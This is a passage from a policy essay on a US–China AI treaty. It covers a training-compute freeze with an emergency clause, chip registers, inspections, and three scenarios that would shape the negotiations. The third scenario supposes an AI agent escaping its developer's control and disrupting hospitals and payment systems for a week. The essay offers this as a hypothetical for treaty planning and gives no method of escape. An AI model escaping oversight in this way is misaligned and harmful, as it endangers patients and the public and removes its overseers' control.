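The most promising combination would begin with a freeze, as the Montreal Protocol did. The United States and China would ban training runs above 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the estimated size of the largest runs of 2026. They would register their chips and admit a permanent inspectorate. An emergency clause would cut the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP for one month and restrict the compute that companies use for AI research. It would take effect after a finding by an expert panel, unless both governments voted against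 it. During that month, negotiators could work from an already drafted text of a stricter treaty. Other states could join through protocols.

The freeze would be a real concession, because at fivefold growth a year the largest runs would reach the limit in about six weeks. It would also be fairly easy to check, since a hidden 90-day run above the limit would need about 385,000 H100s, costing roughly $13 billion and using some 770 megawatts. But 13,000 chips would be enough to violate the emergency limit, so the register would have to be accurate enough for that limit from the start, even though the everyday limit requires much less accuracy.

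Scher and colleagues would have good reason to reject this combination. If they are right that 10²⁴ FLOP is the highest safe limit, the freeze would permit runs 3,000 times too large, and the emergency limit would still be a hundred times too high. The combination would suit governments that take the danger seriously but are not yet convinced that it is close.

### How the conditions differ in three scenarios

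The outcomes in these scenarios are reasoned judgements, not forecasts.

| Condition | Steady progress, narrow US lead | Sudden acceleration | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders see the same danger | Partly | Only if companies disclose what they know | Yes, for a time |
| Neither expects a decisive win | Possibly, if Washington accepts that its lead is small | No, the leader becomes more confident | More likely than before |
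| Each can bear inspection | Chip counts at civilian sites | Only inspections that have already begun | At the sites involved, with suspicion elsewhere |
| Each can bind its companies | The United States needs a new law | Only under existing laws | New laws could pass quickly |
| The agreement can pass at home | A political commitment now, perhaps a law later | Only powers approved earlier | Probably, within months |

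### Steady progress with a narrow American lead

In one scenario, compute and methods keep improving at recent rates, American companies lead by about six months, and no disaster occurs. MacAskill's one-month pause would use up a sixth of that lead, so an American president would be reluctant to pause first. But a small lead also makes winning less certain, which strengthens the case for a treaty that binds both countries at once. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing, a government with a 55% chance of winning should prefer a mutual stop once the risk of catastrophe reaches about 1%. With a 70% chance of winning, the threshold would be about 4%.

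Within one month, the two governments could publish a list of incidents to report and name the officials who will run the incident channel. Other disputes could interfere with even these steps, because AsiaOne reports that the future of their tariff truce also appears to depend on the December meeting in Miami. Within six months, they could exchange the locations and capacities of civilian data centres and start giving notice of the largest training runs.

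A freeze might be possible within 24 months if Congress had given a regulator the power to stop a training run and both countries had started a chip register. By then, methods would have improved ninefold if they improve threefold a year, or a hundredfold if they improve tenfold a year. A run at the frozen limit would therefore match a run of between 2.7 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP seems out of reach in this scenario because neither government would be frightened enough to accept it.

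An emergency regime alone might never act unless it had a fixed review date, while the combined design would at least limit compute growth.

### Sudden acceleration

Now suppose that AI systems take over much of AI research and a year's worth of improvement in methods takes a month. A training run under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match the largest models of 2025 in under six months, instead of the nearly six years it would take at today's threefold annual improvement. If the expert panel met once a quarter, it could miss three years' worth of progress between meetings. Companies would have to send it results every week.

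A narrow treaty already in force would help by leaving researchers fewer large experiments to learn from. But a cap on training would not stop existing models from doing research, and the parties would have to lower it every few weeks. An emergency regime is meant for this situation. Without a register and a legal power to stop companies, though, the two leaders could do little in the first month except exchange promises that neither could check.

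With the combined design in place, governments could restrict the largest data centres within days and spend the rest of the month working on the stricter treaty. If the pause held, that treaty could apply provisionally well within six months. If the pause failed, the leading country might by then see no reason to negotiate. At this speed, twenty-four months would bring as much progress in methods as twenty-four years at today's pace, so an agreement started from scratch would almost certainly come too late.

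The register, the panel, the reporting duty, the domestic laws and the treaty text therefore all have to exist beforehand. Even then, a president who expected to win within weeks might ignore the clause. Drafters cannot prevent that, but they could provide for monitoring of the power supply at the largest sites, so that the other side would know within hours.

### An incident that frightens both capitals

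In the third scenario, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and disrupts hospitals and payment systems in the United States and China for a week. Both governments accept the same account of what happened. Leaders would be more willing to sign than in the other two scenarios, but probably only for a year or two.

MacAskill's trigger might not be activated, because it measures how fast AI is advancing and an agent can escape in a year of slow progress. An emergency clause therefore needs a separate trigger for incidents. A compute cap could also look irrelevant. If the agent ran on sixteen chips, voters would demand rules for AI agents before rules for training runs. Negotiators might also put off the harder rules, as they did after Chernobyl. Having a text written in advance could keep them from dealing only with the incident's immediate cause.

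Within one month, both countries could suspend similar systems, share technical evidence and tell negotiators to start from an existing draft. They would also have to avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack. The Associated Press reported that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Its procedures would help if officers were already using them. Within six months, the two countries could finish one or two short treaties, perhaps covering a duty to report incidents and a freeze with inspections at the largest sites. Within 24 months, the Senate could approve the treaties and inspectors could be at work. A lower cap might also be possible by then, if people were still afraid.

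Much of this depends on the shared account of the incident. Companies would need to have kept records of what their agents did, and each government would need investigators the other trusted. Otherwise each might blame the other for the week of chaos and retaliate. Governments would also benefit from having a forum in place before the alarm, as they had in the Vienna Convention. An AI treaty would have less time than the ozone protocol did, because new models appear every few months. Negotiators could let it take effect as soon as the United States and China had approved it, and admit other states later.
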